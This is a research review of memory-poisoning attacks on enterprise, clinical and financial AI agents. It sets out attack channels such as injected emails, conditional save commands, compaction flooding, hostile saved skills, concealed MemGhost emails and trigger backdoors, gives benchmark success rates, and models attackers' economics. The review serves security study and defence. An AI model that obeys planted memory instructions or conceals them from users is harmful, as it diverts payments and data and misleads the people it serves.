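# Persistent memory in enterprise, clinical and financial AI agents: security risks and attacker incentives

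## What agent memory is and what it means to compromise it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or payment systems. Many agents now have memory that persists between sessions, so users don't have to repeat themselves and the agent can reuse methods that worked before. An attacker can also plant a false entry in this memory, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The agent may act on that entry weeks later, when the attacker is no longer present.

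Memory attacks are most worrying for agents with access to company systems, patient records or money. Attackers won't necessarily concentrate on these agents, because an attack can do great harm without being profitable. For example, a falsified record can badly harm a hospital without earning anyone money. Working out which agents are worth attacking therefore requires some economics, but "memory" has to be defined first because it covers several things that an attacker would have to reach in different ways.

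### From context window to persistent memory

The text a language model can take in at one time is its context window. During a task, the window fills with the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools return. An agent runs in a loop: the model reads the window and picks an action, a tool carries the action out, and the result is added to the window for the next round. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, represents the choice at each step as a = π(o, m, Q), where a is the action, π the agent's policy for choosing it, o what the agent observes, Q the task, and m whatever the agent has drawn from memory. Because the action depends on m as well as on o and Q, a false m can change the action even when the task and the observation are genuine.

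A session is one bounded run of this loop, and the window's contents are lost when it ends. Persistent memory is the information that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. A larger context window improves recall within a session but does not by itself carry anything over to the next (Lin, Hao and colleagues, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), memory turns a stateless tool into a learning collaborator and also enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can try to get in.

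*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides persistent memory into three types by what it holds: factual, experience and procedural. A customer-support agent that handles returns, an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), can illustrate all three. Its factual memory might hold the shop's rule that a customer who received a damaged item within the past seven days qualifies for express replacement. Its experience memory records past actions and their outcomes, such as a refund that settled this customer's complaint last month. Its procedural memory holds the ordered steps the agent follows to process a return.

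Names for the types of memory vary. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) uses terms from cognitive science (semantic, episodic and procedural) and treats the division as a useful idealisation, while Hu and colleagues sort memory into factual, experiential and working. The types also overlap. After hundreds of similar returns, the support agent may condense the episodes into a general rule, a step that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes as fragile and hard to validate. A few false episodes could presumably produce a false rule this way. Dash and colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because a stored procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a stored fact only informs its reasoning.

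### The store, the write and the retrieval

For security purposes, most memory systems fit a simple model that Dash and colleagues write as M = (S, W, R). S is the store. W, the write function, updates the store from the agent's current context. R, the retrieval function, returns some of the stored entries in response to a query. W may run because somebody told the agent to remember something or because the model classified a passage as worth keeping. R also varies by product, with some agents loading their memory at the start of every session and others searching it when a task seems to require it.

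Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, put the same parts in order of time. Before session t the agent retrieves

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval mechanism, which reads the memory as the previous session left it. The retrieved text c(t) joins the request before the model starts to reason. After the session the system writes

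M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)),

where τ(t) is the whole session, from request through tool results to final reply, and U stands for whatever extracting, merging or linking the system performs. On this schedule a hostile document that the agent opens in session 5 can act through memory in session 6 at the earliest. Real agents may also write and retrieve in the middle of a task, so the boundary is less tidy in practice.

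Because U can rewrite what it stores, the text an agent retrieves may differ from the text that was submitted. Dash and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's intended instruction or a paraphrase with the same meaning. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the influence to re-enter the context of a later session and change the agent's output or actions towards the attacker's goal. This stricter criterion is better suited to studying attackers' incentives, because an attacker gains nothing from an entry that is never retrieved.

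Both functions tend to accept content without checking it. Dash and colleagues argue that current systems have no robust way to track provenance, meaning where an entry came from and who authorised it. An agent can save text from a stranger's web page and later treat it as part of its own trusted knowledge.

### Planting, reading and destroying

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or malicious content that influences its later behaviour. In Dash and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot open the memory store, edit the developer's instructions or pose as the user. The attacker can only put content where the agent will come across it, such as in an email or document, and rely on W to store it. The *Memory* entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, describes the aim as making changes that persist into future chat sessions.

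Reading stored secrets is a different kind of attack because it breaches confidentiality and can leave the memory unchanged. Lin and colleagues describe ADAM, an attack that uses an agent's replies to estimate what its private memory is likely to hold, then adapts its next questions accordingly. They count an attempt as successful if it recovers at least one record the attacker had not seen. Other attacks only test whether a known record is in the memory, which can still be damaging if, for example, the record's presence would show that a particular person is a patient at a particular clinic. Memory can also leak without a sophisticated attack. In one set of tests with synthetic users, a memory shared across customers returned one user's entries to another.

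An attacker can also alter or delete what the agent already knows, most directly by breaking into the database. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this kind of privileged access, as Xie and colleagues note, though the literature often classifies it as memory poisoning. We treat it separately here because it requires a break-in, which sending a misleading email does not. ShadowMerge, which Lin and colleagues also review, corrupts existing records more subtly. It uses ordinary interactions to introduce conflicting relations, which the memory system then merges into its graph of facts.

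Deletion mainly threatens availability. For example, an agent that has lost the note about a closed supplier account behaves as if the account were open. Planted entries can also reduce availability, though less severely, without erasing anything. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning reduced the recall of harmless conversation history in three of the five memory systems they tested. Thorough deletion is hard even for the memory's owner. One item can leave traces in summaries, search indexes and shared copies, so a planted entry may come back after an apparently successful clean-up.

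An attacker can use one of these offences to commit another. MITRE says a planted memory may, for example, contain instructions that leak private conversations, which would let the attacker read them.

### Neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to give one. Yang and colleagues show how memory can prolong the effect. In their example, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for this may leak one invoice. If the agent has memory, the same email may lead it to store the false preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left the context window.

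The later sessions can look normal. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note becomes the agent's default rule for expense summaries. When the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent produces a complete one but names a different company as the recipient. Commercial products have had the problem too. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, describes how Cisco researchers turned a routine developer workflow in the coding agent Claude Code into a persistent prompt injection.

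An attack can be both injection and memory poisoning. Xie and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions, in which injection describes how hostile text arrives and memory poisoning describes what it corrupts. The invoice attack is both, but an injection that takes effect at once and leaves no trace in memory is not poisoning. An attacker can also poison a memory without giving any instruction, for example with a document that states a made-up office policy in the matter-of-fact tone of a real one. The agent stores the policy because it looks like a useful fact.

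Training-data poisoning happens earlier than memory poisoning and corrupts the model itself. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain groups because an insider added about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million. The false association is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and affects every hospital that runs the model. A poisoned memory doesn't change the weights and affects only the agents that use that memory store. An operator who finds the entry can at least try to delete it. This distinction is less clear for agents that train on their own experience, since Hu and colleagues count information held in the weights as one form of agent memory.

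Poisoning a document collection is more similar to poisoning memory. Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and placing the best matches in the context window, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who slips a false document into that collection can mislead the agent repeatedly. MITRE lists this separately as *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which an attacker places malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it. Hu and colleagues distinguish a static outside source from a memory that grows out of the agent's own activity, but acknowledge that newer retrieval systems blur the distinction. In most cases, the difference is still that the agent writes its own memory but only reads the document collection.

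A thief with stolen credentials can log in and act directly, whereas an attacker who poisons an agent's memory gets the agent to act under its delegated authority (the actions it may take and the data it may read on someone's behalf). Changing the password shuts out the thief but does not remove a planted memory entry. Memory poisoning can also lead to credential theft, and Dash and colleagues list credential harvesting among the possible effects of a poisoned entry. For example, an agent with a false login procedure in its memory might direct its users to a fake sign-in page.

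### Four boundary cases

Xie and colleagues use a test in their experiments that is useful for doubtful cases. They expose the agent to hostile content, end the session, discard the conversation history and keep only the stored state. They then start a new session with a clean request. If the attacker's goal is still achieved, the influence must have travelled through storage. The test doesn't show who put the content there or whether anyone meant harm.

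When an agent rereads a false note in a patient chart before every appointment, the type of attack depends on who wrote the note. If a person typed it, the agent has only read a bad source, and the case counts as tool data poisoning. A medical scribe agent, which drafts records from consultations, might instead record an invented history from a sham patient and read it back at the next visit. That is memory poisoning, regardless of what the hospital calls the database, because the agent stored malicious content in one session and retrieved it in another. Abtahi and colleagues outline a hypothetical scheme in which coordinated fake visits enter health records through such a scribe. They rate their confidence in it as low and know of no precedent. In a mixed case, the agent reads a note that a person falsified and saves its own summary. Correcting the chart then leaves the agent's false summary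 in place.

How to classify tampering with a portfolio file similarly depends on whether the agent maintains the file and how the attacker changes it. If an investment agent keeps the file as its own running record of holdings and limits, the file is persistent memory. An attacker can poison that memory by feeding the agent a doctored statement that leads it to enter a false figure. An attacker with access to the file can instead alter the record directly. If a broker's system produces the file and the agent only reads it, tampering with the file does not involve the agent's memory.

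These distinctions matter because they separate attacks by what the attacker has to do first, which directly affects what an attack costs. A definition that includes every database an agent can query would hide that difference. Some researchers would still find the distinctions too fine. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) counts files, databases and logs as a form of agent memory, and Xie and colleagues include workspace files and application data in their benchmark of 486 cases. They have a point, because a false number may lead to the same trade whichever file it came from.

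Some agents summarize their context when the window fills. Hostile text in that summary counts as memory poisoning only if the summary outlasts the session. Dash and colleagues describe agents that write such summaries to persistent memory, so hostile text that survives summarization returns in later work. Other agents discard the summary after finishing the current task, which confines the attack to one session. A conversation that the user reopens after a month is harder to classify. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has separate headings for memory and for a single thread of messages. If the system saves the summary and reloads it for what is in effect a new task, it seems right to call it memory.

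An outdated entry is not a compromise if it was true when the agent stored it and no attacker caused the agent to store it. Lin and colleagues note that a former policy can be the right entry to retrieve for an audit of past decisions, even though it would be the wrong guide for today's task. They also describe summaries that turn a user's tentative remark into a firm fact, which is not a compromise either unless somebody engineered the error. These errors can do as much damage as an attack. If an agent pays a supplier's old bank account because nobody updated the entry, the mistake costs its owner the full sum, but no attacker gains anything unless a thief happens to control that account.

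## How a planted entry reaches a later action

For a planted entry to change what an agent does, the agent has to read the attacker's content, write it to memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Any of these steps can fail, so the chance of the whole chain is a product:

P(later action) = P(read) × P(write | read) × P(retrieve | write) × P(act | retrieve),

where each term after the first assumes that the steps before it succeeded. Most experiments fix the first term at 1 by putting the hostile content in front of the agent. Their results therefore don't show how often an email would get past a spam filter, or how often anyone would ask an agent to open a particular document. The other three terms vary widely. One memory system kept 98% of the planted instructions in a recent test, but returned them in only a third of later sessions and led the agent to obey in fewer than 8%.

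### Four ways to get written down

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content.

In the first case, a passage tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it in the passage's wording. Only the user should be able to trigger this, but a sentence in a web page can also do it.

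The second channel depends on the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. If these include saving anything relevant or important, the agent may store anything it reads. A made-up office policy can then enter memory without a command to save it.

Compaction, the third channel, saves the summary that an agent makes when its context window is nearly full or a session ends. An attacker can influence the timing with a long document, which fills the window and can trigger compaction while the hostile text is still in it. The attacker can also repeat a claim in several places in slightly different words, because the summarizing model tends to treat repeated claims as important and keep them.

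The fourth channel is the reusable skill. Some agents write up the steps they took after finishing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error, so that they can follow them again. If an attacker gets a hostile step into a task that otherwise succeeds, the agent may save that step along with the legitimate ones. For example, an agent that once fetched a configuration file from the attacker's server while setting up some software could fetch it from there every time it repeats the setup.

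In all these channels, the attacker is an outsider who can only leave content for the agent to find. Someone with an account on a shared agent can also try to plant entries by asking ordinary questions, a risk that matters most for clinical systems.

### The weaknesses behind the channels

Dash and colleagues trace the four channels to nine weaknesses, two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding system.

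The first channel exists because a language model receives everything in its context window as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), with no structural boundary between instructions and data. When several sources share the window, the model also can't reliably tell which one a passage came from, so the agent may give a stranger's claim as much weight as the user's own statement when it decides what to save or summarize.

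The weaknesses in these prompts come from what they leave out. If a retention policy calls for keeping "important" information without defining the term, what gets kept depends on the model's interpretation. A compaction prompt that doesn't mention sources can produce a summary that mixes trusted and untrusted material. Developers can at least rewrite these prompts.

At the system level, nothing usually checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself, and all sources feed into one shared context. Outside content can push the agent over the compaction threshold. New skills also enter memory without inspection, which is a more serious problem in agents that refine their own skills. Such an agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated and builds revisions around it. Later steps may depend on the hostile one, so an operator who finds it would presumably have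 to repair the procedure as well as delete the hostile step.

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still be open to some of these attacks, because a false fact isn't an instruction and the agent can store it while following its rules. Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if its text contains a recognisable marker, such as a command to remember something, and weak-signal if the text looks like ordinary information. Detectors built for prompt injection catch strong-signal attacks more often.

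### What MPBench measured

To find out how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases covering tasks such as email, web browsing, calendars and running code. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. In each case, the agent performs a task that exposes it to hostile content. A second language model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. If it finds either, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the second model checks whether the agent's behaviour reflects the planted entry.

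On average, the attacks wrote to memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. After a successful write, the entry influenced the next session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. The second rate covers only successful writes, so the chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of the two rates. The table gives this product for each attack class.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Influence once written | Both | HERMES: written | Influence once written | Both |
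|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim, saved at compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
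| Hostile step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

A conditional command instructs the agent to save something only after the user says something routine, such as "yes". It had the highest success rate on both agents, about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. On OpenClaw, its advantage over a plain command nearly disappears when success requires the agent to both store the command and follow it later. The agent stored conditional commands almost four times as often as plain ones, but followed them much less often afterwards. Counting only successful writes would therefore have greatly overstated the danger of the conditional attack.

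HERMES is easier to poison partly because it saves more under a more permissive retention policy. It compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile content reaches easily. It also copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Saving more and loading memory every session are useful for long projects, but Dash and colleagues conclude that the more freely an agent writes and retrieves memories, the easier it is to poison.

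The test set-up limits how far these rates apply elsewhere. Both agents used the same model, and another might behave differently. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the content as a block of text labelled untrusted, instead of having it fetch the content with a tool. That label may have made the agents more careful than they would be in practice. But the follow-up question always concerned the subject of the planted entry, which helps the attacker. MPBench also combines retrieval and action in one rate, so a low rate could mean that the agent failed to find the entry or that it found the entry and ignored it.

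### Why stored entries often go unused

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures retrieval and action separately and follows the agent for longer. It chains tasks from office work, travel, banking and Slack into sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The hostile text normally appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first session, and the attacker does nothing more. The attacker's goals are small and easy to check, such as a $10 transfer to a particular account or a recommendation for a particular hotel.

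Of the 155 trajectories, 93 keep the agent in one domain and 31 move it among all four. The other 31 repeat these mixed sequences with a memory that already holds harmless conversations from an average of about 48 sessions. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Graphiti keeps a graph of entities and relations. Letta combines searchable archives with a small core memory that the agent always sees. Mem0 stores short facts that a model extracts from each session, and Memora links such facts to the episodes they came from.

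The table's last four columns give the later-session success rate, which is the share of sessions after the entry was planted in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Plain payload: stored | Plain payload: retrieved | Success: plain, one domain | Success: optimised, one domain | Success: mixed domains | Success: mixed domains, filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
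| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 21.02% | 44.01% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 7.76% | 9.31% | 2.73% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 15.30% | 46.26% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 7.90% | 21.02% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 20.38% | 29.76% | 8.44% | 5.32% |

A planted instruction can be stored but not retrieved, because a memory system may search something other than the full text it keeps. Graphiti saves each session as an episode but answers searches with short facts about how entities are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the episode contained the hostile instruction word for word, but the returned facts left it out. Memora, by contrast, sometimes retrieved a harmless fact and then followed its link to the episode containing the attack.

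Entries also compete for a limited number of search results. Filling the memory with benign history barely changed how often the systems stored the attack, but A-MEM's retrieval rate fell from 70% to 38%, and Memora's from 74% to 44%.

Even a retrieved entry often has no effect. With plain payloads, roughly one retrieval in four led to the attacker's goal, and for Mem0 only one in seven did. Relevance explains some of this, since an instruction about bank transfers has little bearing on a task like comparing rental cars. On the mixed trajectories, an agent using A-MEM acted on 27% of retrievals when the task belonged to the attack's own domain and on 5% otherwise. The rate also depends on the model. With Letta and the same optimised payloads, GLM-5.3-Flash had the hostile entry in context in every later session and acted on it in 15% of them. GPT-5.6-Luna had it in context in only 72% of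 sessions but acted on it in 46%.

A stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) produced the optimised payloads by repeatedly rewriting the hostile text and testing each version in a separate simulated environment. It received a description of the target's memory system and feedback on where each attempt had failed. On Letta, this raised the retrieval rate from 65% to 72% and the share of retrievals that led to action from 24% to 64%, so the new wording mostly made the entry more persuasive once the agent saw it.

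Some of the optimised attacks were also less noticeable at first, which would help an attacker stay hidden. On Graphiti, the agent obeyed the instruction in the planting session in 4% of runs, down from 23% with the plain version, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often later. On Letta, users might well notice the optimised attack, because the agent completed only 54% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 69% under the plain one.

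When an agent follows a planted entry, the record of that session also goes into memory and may create a second entry with the same instruction. With optimised payloads, 63% of the poisoned retrievals on A-MEM included at least one entry created this way.

With a filled memory, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.32%, far below the 9 to 46% that optimised payloads achieved in a single domain. Much of that drop comes from mixing the domains, as the table shows, so the benign history does not explain all of it. A low rate per session can still mean a fairly high rate per victim. With Memora and a filled memory, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. That may be enough for a thief who needs a single transfer, but is much less useful to someone who wants every invoice.

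On the mixed trajectories, the attack succeeded most often against Letta, but its success rate fell to zero once Letta's memory was full. Letta's core memory probably explains both results. The agent sees the core in every session, and an instruction that entered it early still had a success rate of about 15% more than 30 sessions later, while the rates for the other four systems declined. When the memory was full, existing content seems to have kept the instruction out of the core. In a separate single-domain test, planting the optimised payload halfway through the trajectory cut the attack's success rate against Letta from 46% to under 7%, while the rate against Mem0 rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. Agents may therefore be most vulnerable in their first weeks, at least with this kind of memory.

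### A single email

An attacker who plants an entry in a file that the agent loads every time doesn't have to rely on search to retrieve it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called MemGhost around this idea in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. The attacker sends one email to someone whose agent reads their inbox, and gets no feedback and no second attempt. The researchers count the attack as successful only if the agent stores a false memory, gives the user no sign of having done so, and is influenced by that memory in a later session.

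They trained a small language model to write the emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent with a simulated inbox and memory files. Each email x aimed at planting a memory m received the score

R(m, x) = R_inj × (R_stl + λ).

R_inj scores the stored entry and is zero if the agent stored nothing. R_stl is higher when the agent's visible reply reveals less of it. The small constant λ gives some credit to early attempts that plant the memory but reveal it to the user. If the entry lands in storage that the agent has to search, R_inj is multiplied by 0.2, so training favours writing to the files loaded into every session. The researchers varied the imitation agent's model and instructions to keep the emails from depending on one set-up. After training, the model can write an email for a new target memory in one pass.

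The test used a real mail server and mixed each hostile email with harmless ones. On 56 cases kept out of training, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% against an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are for background runs, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and contacts the user only if something seems to need attention. When the user asked for the inbox check, success fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either agent. Emails developed on the imitation agent also succeeded 82.1% of the time in background runs on HERMES and 80.4% on another agent, NanoClaw.

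The OpenClaw result is far above the 9% in MPBench, but the two tests used different models, and MemGhost's emails had been trained for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues also describe OpenClaw as loading certain core files into every session, whereas Dash and colleagues describe it as searching memory on demand. An attack aimed at those core files would avoid the search step, where most of the MPBench attacks appear to have failed.

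The choice of cases also favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate false memories, inserted each one by hand into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. The 87.5% comes from the same agent and model, so the last step, changing the agent's behaviour, had already worked once for every case in the test. If the discarded candidates counted as failures, the rate would be about 47%. The selection doesn't affect the results for the earlier steps. In background runs, OpenClaw stored the false memory in 96.4% of cases and never revealed it to the user.

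Each run began with a clean workspace and ended with a question written to bring up the planted memory. The MemoryDojo results suggest that the attack would succeed less often against an agent with months of history and questions that weren't written for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues also didn't model spam filtering or the gradual loss of entries over weeks of use.

Concealment often failed when the user asked the agent what it had checked and done. Full success fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of these cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. Asking therefore helps only if the user reads the answer and removes the entry, and no user is present to ask during a background run. Some models reveal the attack without being asked. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the memory in 98.2% of foreground cases but kept it hidden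 in only 21.4%, because it tended to include its reasoning in the visible reply.

### Memory that filters before it stores

Mem0 stored only 61% of the plain payloads in MemoryDojo, probably because it has a model extract facts from each session and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an attack developed for this kind of selective memory. The planted entry contains a short trigger phrase and is meant to stay inactive until a later query contains the same phrase.

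Earlier trigger attacks attach a trigger phrase to false content that has no logical connection to it. These attacks can fail against selective memory, where a model extracts what to store, because the model may drop the phrase as noise, store it separately from the false content, or reword it so that later queries no longer match. Wang and colleagues adapted one such attack, AgentPoison, to work through conversation. It succeeded on 72% of triggered queries to a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but on only 2% when the assistant used Mem0, which stores selectively.

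MemPoison puts the trigger and the false content in one sentence and makes each depend on the other, so the model that extracts memories is more likely to keep them together. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they rewrite text.

The attack then has to make sure that a triggered query retrieves the right entry. These memory systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and return the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Wang and colleagues choose a trigger that pulls any text containing it towards the same region. Their procedure reduces the average squared distance

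L = (1/B) Σ ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − μ‖²,

where E gives the embedding, T(τ, sᵢ) is a sentence joining the trigger τ to sample text sᵢ, B is the number of samples and μ is the centre of their embeddings. A second term penalises triggers whose region lies close to ordinary text, to keep the entry from surfacing in response to unrelated questions. The attacker can do all this on a local embedding model, and the resulting triggers worked against many others, though not equally well.

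The researchers tested personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 harmless entries already in memory. With one planted entry, attacks succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time on A-MEM, Mem0 and a third system, LangMem. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within about four percentage points of its normal level. In a further test, the retrieval rate for planted entries stayed above 95% as the number of harmless entries grew to 7,000.

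A large memory offered much more protection in MemoryDojo, where the planted entry had to compete on relevance to whatever the user asked. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every query that counted towards the success rate already contained the trigger, which was mainly why the entry was retrieved. The difficulty for the attacker is getting the trigger into a real user's query. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a document that the user will ask the agent to summarize, or choosing words that the user is likely to type anyway. They didn't measure how often either would work, so the 77 to 95% is best read as the success rate once the trigger is in the query.

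The attack's main route is conversation with an agent whose memory several people share, such as a workplace assistant that keeps notes on a whole Slack channel. The attacker needs an account or a compromised colleague, which is more than MemGhost requires. Wang and colleagues propose web pages, shared documents and emails as alternative routes for agents with private memory.

Wang and colleagues also tried the attack on HERMES through its normal chat interface, by presenting malicious medical advice as the user's own preference. It succeeded 100% of the time with three of the models, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus rarely stored the advice. In an earlier test, where a separate mechanism wrote the memory and Opus only composed the answers, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. They infer that safety training works better when a model is deciding what to store than when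 it is using what it has retrieved, which would make a planted entry harder to catch once it is in memory. The comparison is imperfect, because harmful medical advice may be easier to recognise than other false content.

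## How attackers choose their targets

An attacker who knows how to poison an agent's memory still has to decide whether the attack is worthwhile and whose agent to target. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated such decisions as ordinary economic choices, arguing that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Criminals can therefore have the same motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

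### The expected gain

Becker defined the expected utility of an offence, in slightly different letters, as

EU = q·U(Y − F) + (1 − q)·U(Y),

where Y is the offender's income from the offence, q the probability of conviction, F the punishment converted into money, and U a function for how much the offender values each level of income. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − qF. Attacks on computers often fail, and they cost money whether or not they succeed, so it helps to split Y into its parts. The expected net gain from an attack is then

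E = s × G − C − q × F.

The success probability s is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. For memory poisoning, it is the product of the four probabilities in the previous section, including the probability that the agent reads the hostile text.

G is the attacker's gain, which is what the attacker can use or turn into money if the attack works. Stolen data that the attacker can't use or sell has a G of zero, however much its owner would have paid to keep it private. Cashing out also reduces G. A thief with a million stolen bank passwords still has to recruit people to pass the money through their own accounts, and they take a share.

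C is the cost of the attempt, which covers software, servers, research on the victim and the attacker's own time. Becker's approach values that time at what the attacker could earn elsewhere, so C is higher for a programmer with a good legitimate job than for an equally skilled one without.

The expected penalty is q × F, where F includes the monetary equivalent of prison time and any loot the police recover. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, adapted Becker's model to computer theft and pointed out that a thief in a foreign jurisdiction can be hard to catch and convict. For many online criminals q is presumably close to zero, so their decision to attack depends almost entirely on s, G and C.

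The formula does not include the victim's loss. Becker also separated harm from gain, defining the net damage to society as the harm from an offence minus the offender's gain. Harm is the usual reason for outlawing an act, but of the two, only the gain affects the offender's decision. The two amounts are similar in a theft of money, because the thief receives what the victim loses, but they can differ greatly when someone falsifies a hospital record.

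The simple version of the formula also assumes that attackers are neutral about risk, so doubling the chance of conviction while halving the punishment does not affect deterrence. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, and inferred that these offenders liked risk. They were mostly burglars, robbers and car thieves in the 1960s or earlier, so the finding may not apply to computer crime. If it does, some attackers will try to breach a valuable target despite a low chance of success, even when the expected gain is slightly negative.

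Attackers also work from estimates. Someone who wrongly believes that an agent controls a large account may attack it. In that case, the formula describes how much the attacker thinks the agent controls better than how much it actually controls.

### Mass attacks and tailored attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2010), divides attacks by how their cost grows. The cost of a scalable attack hardly rises with the number of victims, while a targeted attack needs separate work for each one. Phishing is scalable because, once the infrastructure exists, sending ten million emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's paper.

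A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so they have to earn more from each. For example, suppose one attacker sends the same poisoned document to 100,000 agents, and another prepares an attack on a single agent that can move $500,000. Both ignore the risk of punishment.

| | Mass attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked | 100,000 | 1 |
| Gain per success | $5 | $500,000 |
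| Total cost | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | s |
| Expected net gain | $8,000 | $500,000 × s − $20,000 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.4% | 4% |

The mass attack succeeds 2,000 times and brings in $10,000, for a net gain of $8,000. The tailored attack must succeed 5.6% of the time to match that gain on average. At that rate it fails more than nine times in ten, and the attacker loses $20,000 each time, which would deter one with little money to lose. A 2% chance of conviction with a penalty equivalent to $500,000 would add $10,000 to the tailored attack's expected cost and raise its break-even success rate from 4% to 6%.

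Memory poisoning could reach these rates. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a planted entry worked at least once in 45% of runs on one memory system that already held a long history. If an attacker could get the target agent to read the hostile text one time in ten, the overall rate would be about 4.5%, just above break-even. But the goals in those experiments were as small as a $10 transfer, and a $500,000 payment would probably face more checks.

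Herley argued that targeted attacks pay only if value is both concentrated and visible. If 990 of 1,000 agents control $500 each and the other ten control $500,000 each, the average is about $5,500. An attacker who spends $20,000 on each randomly chosen agent loses money on average, even if every attack succeeds. If the attacker can identify the ten rich agents, each is worth attacking at any success rate above 4%. Attackers therefore need a way to identify valuable agents from outside, and an agent whose great authority is unknown to outsiders has some protection from targeted attacks.

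Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone attacking millions of people at once has to make a profit across the whole population. For such an attacker, they rejected the usual security advice that a system is only as strong as its weakest link because an attacker will find it. In their example, knowing the name of somebody's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

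Some memory attacks, like guessing a password from the name of someone's dog, require knowledge of the particular victim. An attacker who plants a false preference for a supplier must know which suppliers the victim uses. A made-up rule about copying invoices to an "audit address" would suit almost any company, so the attacker can write it once and reuse it. Herley also points out that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which reduces what each of them earns. The $5 per agent in the example might therefore fall if a second gang attacked the same agents.

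### Thieves who reuse a method

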